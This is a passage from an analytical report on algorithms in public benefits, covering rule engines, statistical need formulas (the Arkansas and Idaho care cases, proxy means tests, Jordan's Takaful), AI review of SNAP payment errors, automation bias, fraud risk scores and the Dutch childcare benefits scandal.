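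Past appeal rulings are a second source of tests. Staff can enter the facts a judge found and compare the engine's result with the judge's. A mismatch may mean the engine is wrong, the law has since changed, or the judge made a mistake, and a lawyer should record which. California publishes its hearing decisions in a database, and Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla drew their cases from it. Appeals over-represent disputed situations and miss people who never complained, so the test set also needs ordinary households. How many it needs depends on how small an error rate the agency wants to rule out.

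A lawyer or policy specialist should approve each rule separately, with the regulation beside it, rather than sign off on the whole system at once, because nobody can keep thousands of provisions in mind. Whoever wrote a rule, whether a person or a model, should not also write its tests. If a model misreads a regulation and repeats the mistake in the test, the rule will pass. A stronger check is to have a second team code the same regulations independently, run both versions on many thousands of invented households and send every case where the results differ to a lawyer. PolicyEngine could serve as the second version for some programmes.

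Each rule also needs start and end dates, and the engine should choose the version by the month the benefit is for, not the day the calculation runs. In a simple test using the cook's case, with the same pay and rent, the benefit should be $571 for September 2026 and $598 for October. If the office recalculates September's benefit during an overpayment review in 2028, it should still get $571.

### Where the rules need a person's judgement

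Some legal terms have no formula. SNAP can disqualify a worker who quits a job without "good cause", and no list can cover every reason a person might have. Lawyers call such terms open-textured because their meaning is clear in typical cases but needs judgement in borderline ones. If the cook had quit because her new shifts ended after the last bus, an official would have to consider whether she could have got home another way and whether she had asked for different hours.

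A programmer can settle such a question without meaning to. If the software lists five accepted reasons for quitting and an applicant has a sixth, the applicant is refused under a rule that no legislature passed. A caseworker should decide whether there was good cause and enter that decision in the rule engine, with the evidence and the reason. A language model can help by drafting questions for the cook or finding earlier rulings about transport. Deciding who counts as a household needs the same care. Whether the sisters buy and cook their food separately makes a difference of $270 a month, and their shared address doesn't show whether they do.

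The complete hybrid design runs in this order:

1. Before the system handles any claims, a language model drafts each rule from the regulation and cites its source. Testers run the threshold cases and past rulings, and a lawyer approves the rule and its dates.
2. When a claim arrives, a language model reads the documents and leaves doubtful fields for a person. The claimant sees the facts and can correct them.
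3. Ordinary software lists the open-textured questions that the case raises, such as good cause or who shares food. A caseworker asks the claimant about them, decides each one and writes down why.
4. The rule engine selects the rules in force for the month concerned and calculates the amount, with no language model involved. It stores every intermediate figure.
5. A caseworker certifies the result. If it would refuse, cut or end a benefit, the caseworker first compares the facts that caused this with the original documents, and the claimant gets any hearing the law requires before the change takes effect.
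6. Software copies the figures and legal reasons from the calculation into the notice. A language model may simplify or translate the surrounding text, but it can't change an amount, a date or a reason.
7. When someone finds a faulty rule, a lawyer approves the correction and the engine recalculates every case that used the old version. The office pays the households it underpaid without waiting for them to appeal.

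## Setting a benefit by statistical estimate

A rule engine can calculate the cook's $598 because every fact it needs is on a payslip, a lease or a form. No document records how many hours of help a man with cerebral palsy needs each week, or how much a street vendor's family lives on in a country where few people have payslips. An agency that bases benefits on such facts has to rely on a professional's judgement or on a formula fitted to data about other people. Like a risk score, such a formula is a stochastic system even though it always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

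### Care hours in Arkansas

Medicaid pays for carers who help disabled and older people wash, eat and get out of bed, so that they can live at home instead of in a nursing home. For years, nurses in Arkansas visited each person and set the weekly hours by their own judgement. Lecher (2018) reports in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that the state considered this system open to favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In January 2016 it merged two home-care programmes into one, ARChoices. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the federal Medicaid agency approved the merger on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours.

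The tool was Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), a method first designed for nursing homes. Nurses still visited, but they now asked 286 set questions, according to a Guardian article in the AI Incident Database. An algorithm used about 60 items to place each person in a group with a fixed number of hours. Those hours could at best match the group's average need. If people in a group needed between 25 and 50 hours a week and each received 35, a woman who needed 50 would go 15 hours short, and the nurse who saw this could not add any.

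Almost half of the people in ARChoices lost hours, including Tammy Dobbs, discussed earlier. The new assessment cut the care of a man named Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and whose parents look after him, from 56 hours a week to 32. He appealed, which put the cut on hold, and won, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers, describes people who lay in their own waste and developed bed sores because nobody was there to turn them.

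Some of the cuts were mistakes. The Markup (2020) reported that during the litigation, advocates discovered the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. A programmer can correct such an error, but that would not have helped the woman who needed 50 hours, because the software had applied the method to her as its designers intended.

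The courts ruled mostly on what the state had told people. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a federal judge dismissed the claim that the state lacked clear standards but found that its notices did not properly explain the cuts. Seven people then sued in state court over how the state had adopted RUGs. In November 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them. Their average cut was 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In May 2018, the trial judge barred the state from using RUGs for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly, because its public notice had not disclosed the change of method. Davis reports in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that the judge held the department in contempt the following week.

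Neither ruling was based on whether the hours were enough, so the state could bring back the same algorithm if it announced it properly. A legislative panel allowed a new version of the rule that year, although one of its chairmen said RUGs was not the system legislators wanted. The state could not return to relying on nurses' judgment. The federal agency wrote that it "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

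In January 2019 Arkansas replaced RUGs with the Arkansas Independent Assessment, or ARIA. Nurses employed by the contractor Optum ask the questions, and an algorithm places each person in a tier. The plaintiffs' lawyers write that 30% of the people in the programme were ineligible for any care under ARIA. Three of them sued because the state had cut or ended their care before hearing their appeals, which left them without services for two to three months. The state called this a mistake. In *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie* (2022), a federal appeals court allowed the suit to continue, including claims against individual officials. The state later settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to improve its notices and appeals.

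### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care at home. The formula that set the budget started with a sum called the constant and added or subtracted dollars for each answer on an assessment. For one woman, the constant was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments for items such as feeding and nursing.

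A state employee had used statistical software to choose these amounts by relating people's past spending to their assessments. The formula predicted spending, which can differ from need. Someone who had gone without care because her old budget was too small would appear to need little.

After the department refitted the model, one man's budget fell from $52,000 to $34,000. His lawyer, Ritchie Eppink, told a US Senate committee that the state first refused to explain its method, calling it a trade secret (*Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, 2023). A court order revealed an Excel spreadsheet with the formulas in hidden cells. None of the officials Eppink questioned could say why the new model had cut some budgets so severely.

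The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) in *K.W. v. Armstrong* describes how the state built the formula. Staff began with 3,512 records and threw out about 1,300 as plainly erroneous. Hundreds more had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the department's systems, and one person's budget was listed as $24 million. The software used 733 records, about a fifth of the original set, and these included too few people from the region around Caldwell.

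The state replied that 733 records were enough for statistical significance. That would be a good answer if the missing records resembled the others and the question were about averages. Suppose people's true costs differ from the formula's prediction with a standard deviation of $8,000. With 733 sound records, the state would know the average cost to within about $600, but about a third of people would still need at least $8,000 more or less than the formula gave them. Collecting more records would not change that.

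The state estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of the roughly 3,600 participants too little, or 360 to 540 people. It pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but Judge Lynn Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics". Under an earlier form of human review, which the state abolished, reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. People with the worst budgets were probably the most likely to ask for a review, so reviewers would have raised a smaller share if they had reconsidered every budget.

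Winmill held that the unreliable formula arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits and so violated due process, though he said he was "not requiring perfection". The department had never checked how many budgets were too small, and on legal advice it had stopped testing the formula during the lawsuit. Its appeals were also poor at catching errors, because reviewers could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which no written standard defined, and hearing officers could not change a budget. The court ordered the department to write a standard, find each person a suitable representative, allow challenges to the assessment booklet, and improve and regularly test the formula.

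The court approved a settlement in January 2017. The department agreed to build a new system, aiming to finish in two years. In the meantime, people could keep their budget from the earlier method if it was higher. The department then chose an assessment whose publisher would not let participants see the manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the plaintiffs, a magistrate judge ruled in 2023 that this secrecy "defies logic". The publisher pulled out, and the state had to start again.

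In 2025 the court held the department in civil contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline (*Memorandum Decision & Order*). It found that the department had acted reasonably in choosing the assessment but had then delayed the launch without asking the court. The department blamed federal funding conditions, the publisher and the plaintiffs' objections. In November 2025, nearly fourteen years after the lawsuit began, the ACLU of Idaho's page on *K.W. v. Armstrong* still reported no fair replacement.

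### Predicting poverty from a floor and a fridge

In many poorer countries most people work without payslips or tax records, so agencies cannot look up their income. A common substitute is the proxy means test, a formula that predicts how much a household consumes from things an official can see. Statisticians first take a national survey that measured several thousand households' consumption in detail. They then fit a regression:

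ln(consumption per person) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

The x's are visible facts, such as the number of children, the type of floor and whether there is a refrigerator. The programme collects these facts from each applicant, adds up their weights to predict the household's consumption, and pays households whose predicted consumption is below a cutoff.

Suppose the constant is 4.60, each child subtracts 0.12 and a cement floor adds 0.25. A family with three children and a cement floor scores 4.49, which corresponds to a predicted $89 per person a month. If the cutoff is $80, the programme refuses the family. With an earth floor the prediction would be $69, and the programme would pay. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.4, there is a 39% chance that the refused family really lives on less than $80.

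The test's error rate depends on how much of the variation in consumption it explains. If it explains half, and both consumption (on the log scale) and the prediction errors follow a bell curve, a programme that pays the 20% of people with the lowest scores will miss 43% of the poorest 20%, and 43% of its places will go to people who are better off. If the programme instead pays everyone whose predicted consumption is below the true poverty line, it will miss 61% of the poorest 20%. This is because a regression pulls its predictions towards the average, which tends to make very poor households look less poor than they are.

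Real results can be worse. In 2018 the economists Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle tested the method on surveys from nine African countries. When the standard test was used to find the poorest fifth of people, it missed about four in five of them, and nearly half of the people it selected were not in the poorest fifth. No method they tried cut the poverty rate by more than about a quarter, even with a budget large enough to end poverty if the program had known exactly how poor each person was. An equal payment to everyone did as well or almost as well.

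A 2023 study of six countries by Emily Aiken, Tim Ohlenburg and Joshua Blumenstock found that a proxy means test loses 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy a year, although programmes typically refit theirs only every five to eight years. In Togo, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues predicted poverty from mobile phone records during the pandemic. This method missed fewer poor people than choosing whole districts did, but more than a full national household register would have.

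### Jordan's Takaful programme

Since 2019, Jordan's National Aid Fund has run Takaful, a cash assistance programme partly financed by the World Bank. Its algorithm ranks families using 57 indicators. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists it among contested public systems because proxies such as utility use misclassify poor households.

Human Rights Watch made the fullest criticism in its 2023 report, *Automated Neglect*. It interviewed families who owned a car but could not always afford to fuel it, and others who used more electricity because they couldn't afford efficient appliances. The count of household members left out people without Jordanian citizenship. Jordanian women cannot pass citizenship to their children, so the family of a woman married to a foreigner could appear smaller than it was. The fund did not publish the full list of indicators with their weights, so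 a refused family could not check its score. Human Rights Watch called for universal social protection instead.

The World Bank's 2022 book *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* defends targeting in general on the grounds that a fixed budget can reduce poverty more if it goes to fewer people. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose a country has $10 a month for each inhabitant. It can pay everyone $10, or pay $50 to the 20% with the lowest scores. If the test misses 43% of the poorest fifth, people in that group receive $28.50 on average, nearly three times the equal payment.

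That average combines families who get $50 with families who get nothing. Of two equally poor households, one can be refused and go hungry because a relative paid for its cement floor. The score, and so the error, stays the same until somebody collects new data. Paying everyone in a category that officials can verify, such as young children or people over 70, avoids these errors, though it gives each person less. A government with a very small budget may still reasonably choose the score, but it should not treat a refusal as proof that the family is not poor.

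### What can be exact about an estimate

The legal entitlement determines what an agency must get exactly right. If the law grants a payment to every household with a score below a published cutoff, the score is the legal condition, so a correctly scored household gets what it is owed even if the formula misestimates its poverty. But the score is only evidence of a person's needs if the law entitles them to care that meets those needs.

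Osman, Paul and Weil, in *Calculated Need*, argue that no score measures need. They obtained the home-care eligibility algorithms of four states and Washington, DC, and found that the same person could qualify in New Jersey and be refused in Washington. In their view, states use the appearance of measurement to hide budget decisions. They are right that the choice of cutoff is political. But a legislature that sets a budget must limit care somehow, and the public can dispute a published cutoff more easily than an unwritten instruction to nurses.

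The agency can apply a published instrument exactly, so that the same answers always produce the same hours. Anyone can then recalculate a result. A tester could have caught the diabetes error by scoring two invented people who differed only in that condition. Officials sometimes keep the weights secret because they fear people will hide their assets. When Indonesia's government added a question about flat-screen televisions to its poverty census in randomly chosen provinces, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions for a while, but television sales did not change. An official can check for a television by visiting the home.

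The agency can also state the margin of error. Experienced nurses would measure it by fully assessing a random sample of people without seeing the formula's answer. If they found 12% of 400 people short of care, the true share would probably be between 9% and 15%. The agency can use such a margin to identify who needs a closer look, such as the family with a predicted $89 against a cutoff of $80.

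Finally, a person whose needs the formula misjudges should be able to get an individual assessment from someone with a written standard and the power to change the amount. Under the fifth question of the acceptability test, a score alone cannot justify a cut where the law promises care according to need. Tech Policy Press points out that the algorithm stays the same even when people win their appeals, so the agency should use each successful appeal to correct the formula. Assessors will judge similar cases differently, as Arkansas feared its nurses would, but a second assessor can check a sample of their decisions.

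Individual assessments cost less than one might expect. Spending four hours at $40 an hour on each of the 540 people whose budgets might have been too low would have cost Idaho about $86,000 a year. In March 2016 the court ordered the state to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234.

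## Checking decisions before payment

Before an office pays a new or renewed SNAP claim, it can have an experienced worker check part of the file, usually the income, and return it to the caseworker if something is wrong. US officials call this a preauthorisation review. If the reviewer notices that the cook earns $1,280 a month, not the $1,820 in her record, the cook gets $598 instead of $436 from the first month. A mistake caught in time adds nothing to the state's payment error rate, or to the share of benefits the state may have to fund.

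States lack the experienced staff to review every file in full, so they have to choose which ones to review. A risk score can put the files most likely to contain errors first, but the reviewer must still search each file for a mistake that may not exist. A language model could instead read the documents in every file and flag a specific mismatch, such as a payslip that differs from the recorded income, so that the reviewer only has to check that mismatch.

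### What the states have bought

States were choosing files for review before they bought AI for the task. *Understanding Risk Assessment in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Payment Accuracy* (Thorn, Baier and colleagues, 2025), a study for USDA, surveyed 44 agencies and found 15 that used a risk tool. Only one of the 15 had used machine learning to develop its tool, and eight described theirs as written instructions or a checklist. Kansas, for example, gives caseworkers a Word document listing the combinations of household size, income and benefit that need a second look.

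The researchers applied three states' criteria to past cases that auditors had checked for errors. The Kansas and Missouri tools rarely flagged a correct case (5% and 9% of the time) but missed many of the wrong ones. Rhode Island's tool caught most of the wrong cases but also flagged many correct ones. During its pilot, staff found that the contractor had programmed it to flag every case with the status "no further actions required".

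It is harder to show that such a tool lowers a state's error rate. Thorn and colleagues could test this only for Minnesota, which used one from 2016 through 2019. The state's error rate was about 1.4 percentage points lower than the trend in six comparison agencies would have predicted. But a single state is limited evidence, and the researchers' own checks suggested that the estimate was biased.

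By mid-2026 many more states were interested in AI. APHSA's *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy* reports a survey of 39 states in which 16 were using tools that flag high-risk cases and 15 more were considering them. Thirty-two states were using or considering AI or automation to lower their error rates.

The Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) checks cases before a worker approves them. It combines AI with fixed rules and runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications. In March 2026 David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health department, told senators that the tool had made 17,500 reviews in three months. According to Blake, these reviews found $150,000 in potential errors, but Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports that the sum came from about 1,500 reviews. Potential errors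 average about $9 a review by the first account and $100 by the second. Neither figure measures how many of the potential errors were real, and the state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case.

Nevada paid about $1 million for a system from SAS, a data analysis company, that scores the state's current cases each month by the likelihood of an error and the money at stake. Because these households already receive benefits, the review can correct only later payments. Nevada's latest published error rate was 6.22%, and state officials estimate that missing the 6% threshold would cost about $44 million a year, according to The Nevada Independent. SAS reports that caseworkers using the scores found $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months.

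If $44 million is 5% of Nevada's benefits, the state issues about $73 million a month, and $130,000 is a little under 0.18% of that. Correcting all of it would lower the error rate from 6.22% to about 6.04%, still just above 6%. SAS gives no figures for underpayments found or for correct cases flagged. Nevada says the tool has not caused wrongful denials or delays.

West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same system. Florida's legislative leaders added a $4 million earmark for an AI contract just before they finalised the state budget, Garcia reports in *Florida may hire an AI vendor*. Seven members of Congress wrote to the state in August to question spending the money on "new and relatively unproven technology". WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026) traces the plan to the new federal cost-sharing law. New York City uses AI to look for mismatched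 calculations before a worker processes a case, a city official says in a report carried by ArcaMax.

Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls such systems untested. Vendors or states may have tested them privately, but there is no public rate of wrong flags for Michigan or Nevada.

### What Michigan's critics asked

On 30 July the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan asked the state for 13 sets of records in a letter, *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026). The ACLU requested the AI tool's test results, its error rates for applicants with limited English, and the number of applications refused after the tool had read them. It also asked for anything that links the tool to the 6% threshold, and whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output.

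The letter also cites a February 2025 USDA memorandum that requires states to get approval before they use machine learning to assess SNAP benefits. States must explain how they will monitor the tool's accuracy and how they would audit its actions in a single case if the claimant appealed. The ACLU asked whether Michigan had gone through this process.

The department does not appear to have published a reply. Its fullest public account came months earlier, in answers to journalists that Route Fifty reported. Its main assurance was that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. It also said that it does not use public-facing generative AI and that applicants' data are secure, but it did not say how well the tool works. It tells applicants that it may verify their information through "data matching and review processes", which few people would take to mean that AI had read their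 file.

### Chohlas-Wood's simulation

There are no results from the states, so the most detailed comparison of risk scores and AI flags is a simulation from New York University. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) estimates what it would cost each state to bring its payment error rate below 6% with risk scores, AI flags, or both.

The data are USDA's public quality control files for fiscal years 2022 to 2024, covering the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia. Each record describes a randomly chosen household and any error auditors found when they reinvestigated its case, including which part of the case was wrong and how the mistake happened. The risk model, built from decision trees, learned from the 2022 and 2023 records and ranked the 2024 cases. The files leave out households that turned out to be ineligible, so the simulated error rates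 generally start a few points below the official ones.

The simulation created its flags without having an AI read any case files. It took the errors that auditors had recorded, randomly dropped some and added false ones. It treated an error as detectable if the papers would probably reveal it. Wages mistyped from a payslip counted as detectable, for example, but income from a job the applicant never mentioned did not.

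| Assumption | Ordinary review of a case chosen by risk score | Review of an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | Whole categories, such as earned income | One possible discrepancy |
| Time per check | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting a real error | 50% | 80% |
| How good the flags are | Not applicable | 80% of detectable errors flagged; 80% of flags real |

Suppose a state's files contain 1,000 detectable errors. The AI flags 800 of them and adds 200 false flags. Reviewers spend about 83 hours on these 1,000 flags and correct 640 errors, which costs $5.21 per correction at the simulation's labour rate of $40 an hour. If the reviewers use risk scores instead, and a third of the top-ranked cases have an income error, they need three ten-minute checks on average to reach one error. They correct it half the time, so each correction takes an hour and costs $40.

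In the combined method, reviewers check every flag and then search the unflagged cases, starting with the riskiest cases each time. Of the 27 jurisdictions that began at or above 6%, combined review brought 26 below it, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Among the 25 jurisdictions where both combined review and risk scores alone succeeded, combined review was cheaper in 22, and risk scores alone cost about seven times as much at the median. Even so, review generally cost far less than the smallest share of benefits a state would otherwise have to pay.

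The results varied with the kind of error. In California, flags alone were enough, while using risk scores took about ten times as much staff time. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of flags while the state's error rate was still above 6%, because too many of its errors were undetectable. The District of Columbia had to remove 57% of its error dollars, but combined review removed only 55%.

Chohlas-Wood then changed the assumptions one at a time.

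| Assumption changed | Cost of risk scores alone, as a multiple of combined review |
|---|---|
| None | About 7 |
| Checking a category takes 20 minutes | 14.0 |
| Checking a flag takes 10 minutes | 4.2 |
| Checking a category takes 5 minutes | 3.5 |
| The ranking puts every case with an error first | 3.0 |
| Ordinary checks correct 80% of errors | 2.8 |

Combined review stayed cheaper throughout, but the main assumptions about ordinary review look pessimistic. The paper cites a state whose experienced workers checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes a case, or about two and a half minutes a category. Cutting the check from ten minutes to five halved the cost ratio. If halving the time again had the same effect, using risk scores alone would cost a little under twice as much as combined review. Fast checks may miss more errors, but a state that already does them well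 would probably gain much less from AI flags than the sevenfold figure suggests.

The assumption about which errors AI can detect matters most for a state that uses flags alone. Flags brought only 14 jurisdictions below 6% with a narrower list of detectable errors, but all 27 with a broader one. Combined review depended less on the list because reviewers still search the unflagged cases. It brought 25 jurisdictions below 6% with the narrower list and all 27 with the broader one.

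The simulation does not measure how well a real model finds errors in SNAP files. It also leaves out the cost of building the system, the delays reviews cause, and the extra documents reviewers demand. It cannot measure wrongful denials because its data cover only households that were receiving benefits.

The simulation also assumes that reviewers lose five minutes on each false flag but never act on one. If they accepted a fifth of the 200 false flags in the example above, they would correct 640 errors and create 40 new ones.

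### Whether the reviewer really checks

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough checking. It can lead a reviewer to cut a benefit because of a wrong flag, or to pass a faulty file because the software flagged nothing. In 2022, Ben Green, the University of Michigan scholar quoted earlier, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies expect.

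Staff who can overrule software may rarely do so, as happened in Polish job centres. From 2014, clerks asked each unemployed person 24 questions, and a program used the answers to assign the person one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could get, and people with the third profile could get little. Clerks could change the profile, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in only 0.58% of cases.

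Clerks may also have changed few profiles because the program was nearly always right, but in a later survey, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work. Panoptykon attributed the few changes to clerks' lack of time, fear of their supervisors' reaction and belief that the computed result was objective. Some clerks may also have recorded the answers differently to avoid a formal override. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government abandoned it the following year.

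Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were more sceptical. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, a tool gives the call worker a risk score from 1 to 20, and the worker recommends whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied those calls in 2020 and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. These workers could doubt the score because they had information about the call and the family's history, whereas the Polish clerks mostly had the same answers that the program had already used.

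Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in 2023, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction about a teacher whose contract was under review, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. This doesn't show that they checked it well, since they may have trusted both sources too much, and a reviewer who assumes that an experienced colleague got the case right would also miss errors.

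A newer experiment tested caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles on difficult but realistic benefit questions. Those without help answered 49% correctly. With suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time, the score rose by 27 percentage points, to about 76%. But wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds on the easiest questions, which most caseworkers could have answered unaided. The caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions, since otherwise they would have scored far above 76% with such an accurate chatbot.

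### Rules for a review that works

A reviewer should see the evidence for a flag. In the cook's case, the screen should show the payslip beside the income on record, with both figures marked. If the office chose the file by risk score, the reviewer needs to know which parts to check, but there is no good reason to show the score. A score of 0.72 can't help the reviewer read a payslip, and it may make her expect a mistake.

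For any flag that could lower a benefit, the software should hold back its suggestion until the reviewer has made her own judgement. It could ask her to enter the monthly income from the payslip, and only then compare her $1,280 with the $1,820 in the record. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that this kind of interface reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did, although people liked it less. Even if this step doubled the time per flag to ten minutes, combined review would still cost less than a quarter as much as risk scores alone at the simulation's median.

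Most files a reviewer sees will have no serious errors, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for hidden objects missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports deal with this by inserting false images of weapons into the X-ray queue. A benefits office can do the same with copies of closed cases, which cannot affect anyone's payment. Some copies should contain an unflagged error and others a false flag. If reviewers accept 20 of 100 false flags, their true acceptance rate is probably between 13% and 29%.

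Reviewers also need time. At ten minutes each, Michigan's 17,500 reviews in three months would have taken about six full-time staff. A manager who gives that queue to only two people has in effect decided that they will accept most flags. But a slow review can delay food benefits. SNAP decisions are due within 30 days, or seven for households that qualify for expedited service, and 15 states told APHSA that they had reduced their focus on timeliness to work on accuracy. If a review isn't finished by the deadline, the office should pay the amount the caseworker calculated and complete the check the next month. The household might then have to repay one month's difference, which will usually harm it less than a month without benefits.

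The office should record each flag, the reviewer's decision and the reason for it. Suppose tests show that 80% of flags are correct, but reviewers dismiss only 2% of all flags. Of every 1,000 flags, 200 are false and reviewers have dismissed 20, so they have accepted at least 180 false ones. Breaking down the figures by reviewer, language and type of document can show where this happens. Managers should not set a target for dismissals, because staff could meet it by dismissing real errors. Having a second reviewer recheck a sample of both accepted and dismissed flags gives a better measure of how well flags are reviewed.

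Refusing a claim should take at least as much effort as approving it. If a reviewer can accept a flag with one click but must write a paragraph and ask a supervisor to dismiss it, a busy reviewer will tend to accept it. The software should require a written reason and a link to a document for either choice. A request for more papers should also need a reason, since a family that misses the letter may lose its benefit. The office should search for underpayments as thoroughly as for overpayments and publish both totals.

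A review limited to cases headed for payment misses families the caseworker has refused. The office could run the same check on a sample of refusals before it sends the letters. About one in six such decisions was wrong in 2023, so reviewers would probably find many to correct, though under present law the extra check would not lower the state's bill.

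## Choosing people for fraud investigation

A reviewer who checks a file before payment looks for wrong figures, which may be the office's own mistakes, while a fraud investigator tries to find out whether the claimant lied. The investigator may search bank records, visit the claimant's home or question the neighbours, and the findings can lead to a penalty or a prosecution. No agency can investigate everyone, so many rank claimants by a risk score and start with the highest scores. How much suspicion a high score deserves depends heavily on how rare fraud is.

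### How many flags are right

Suppose 2% of 100,000 claimants are committing fraud, and a model flags 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants. It flags 1,600 of the 2,000 people committing fraud and 4,900 of the 98,000 who are honest. Only 1,600 of its 6,500 flags are right, so its precision is about 25%. If it flags the cook from the earlier examples, the odds are about three to one that she is honest. The model classifies almost 95% of claimants correctly, which is lower than the 98% that a program would get right by never flagging anyone.

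The general formula is

precision = b × s ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, s is the share of fraud the model catches and f is the share of honest claimants it flags. With the same model, precision rises quickly as fraud becomes more common.

| Claimants committing fraud | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 400 | 4,975 | 7% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
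| 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 4,750 | 46% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |

The agency cannot choose the base rate, but it can choose the score above which it investigates. A higher threshold makes each flag more reliable and lets more fraud through. With fraud at 2%, an invented but typical pattern would be:

| Threshold | Fraud caught | Honest claimants flagged | True flags | False flags | Precision |
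|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 20% | 1,900 | 19,600 | 9% |
| Medium | 80% | 5% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| High | 50% | 1% | 1,000 | 980 | 51% |
| Very high | 20% | 0.1% | 400 | 98 | 80% |

To be right 95% of the time while still catching 80% of fraud, the model could flag only about one honest claimant in 1,160.

Some programmes face much higher base rates. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) cites a US government estimate that thieves took 11% to 15% of unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. At a base rate of 13%, the model in the first example would have a precision of about 70%. But Gilman, a law professor, stresses that organised criminals using stolen identities now commit most benefit fraud. An agency can look for them by checking whether the named person applied, without scoring ordinary households on how they live.

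A flag that is right a quarter of the time can justify a low-cost check of records the agency already holds. Suppose staff compare the 6,500 flagged claims with payroll data, and this clears 90% of the honest claimants and, by mistake, 10% of those committing fraud. That leaves 1,440 true flags and 490 false ones, a precision of about 75%. The gain would be much smaller if the model had already used the payroll data. If the agency then stopped payments before asking any questions, it would harm 490 honest people. An investigator also has to establish intent, which neither the score nor the payroll record can show.

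### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents pay for childcare and receive an allowance that covers much of the cost. The tax authority's benefits office pays the allowance in advance and settles the exact amount after the year ends. In 2013, news that gangs had registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses to collect allowances led politicians to demand tougher checks. The benefits office set up a team to pursue childminding agencies it suspected of fraud. It also began using a risk classification model to choose applications for manual checks.

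The model was trained on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model gave people without Dutch nationality higher scores, and that officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The office did not need to know a parent's nationality, because the law bases the allowance on lawful residence, and a foreign parent with a residence permit qualifies on the same terms as a Dutch one. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

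The debts came from the way the office applied the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves and prove it. If a parent could not prove her whole contribution, the office treated her as having no right to any allowance that year. For example, a family might have childcare costs of €12,000, an allowance of €10,800 and a contribution of €1,200. If the mother could prove only €1,000 of her contribution, the office claimed back all €10,800. A proportional rule would have based the allowance on the €11,800 in costs she could prove, and she would have owed €180.

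Officials made this worse by stopping payments to hundreds of families because of suspicions about the childminding agency the families used, often before finding anything against the parents. They also labelled many parents as acting with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from the usual payment plans. A mother with a €10,800 debt and no payment plan could lose her wages, her car and then her home.

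Appeals did not stop it. Parents waited months or years for replies to their objections, and the office left relevant documents out of the files it gave the courts. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the office could reduce the allowance proportionally. A parliamentary inquiry described the affair as an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Later that year, the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

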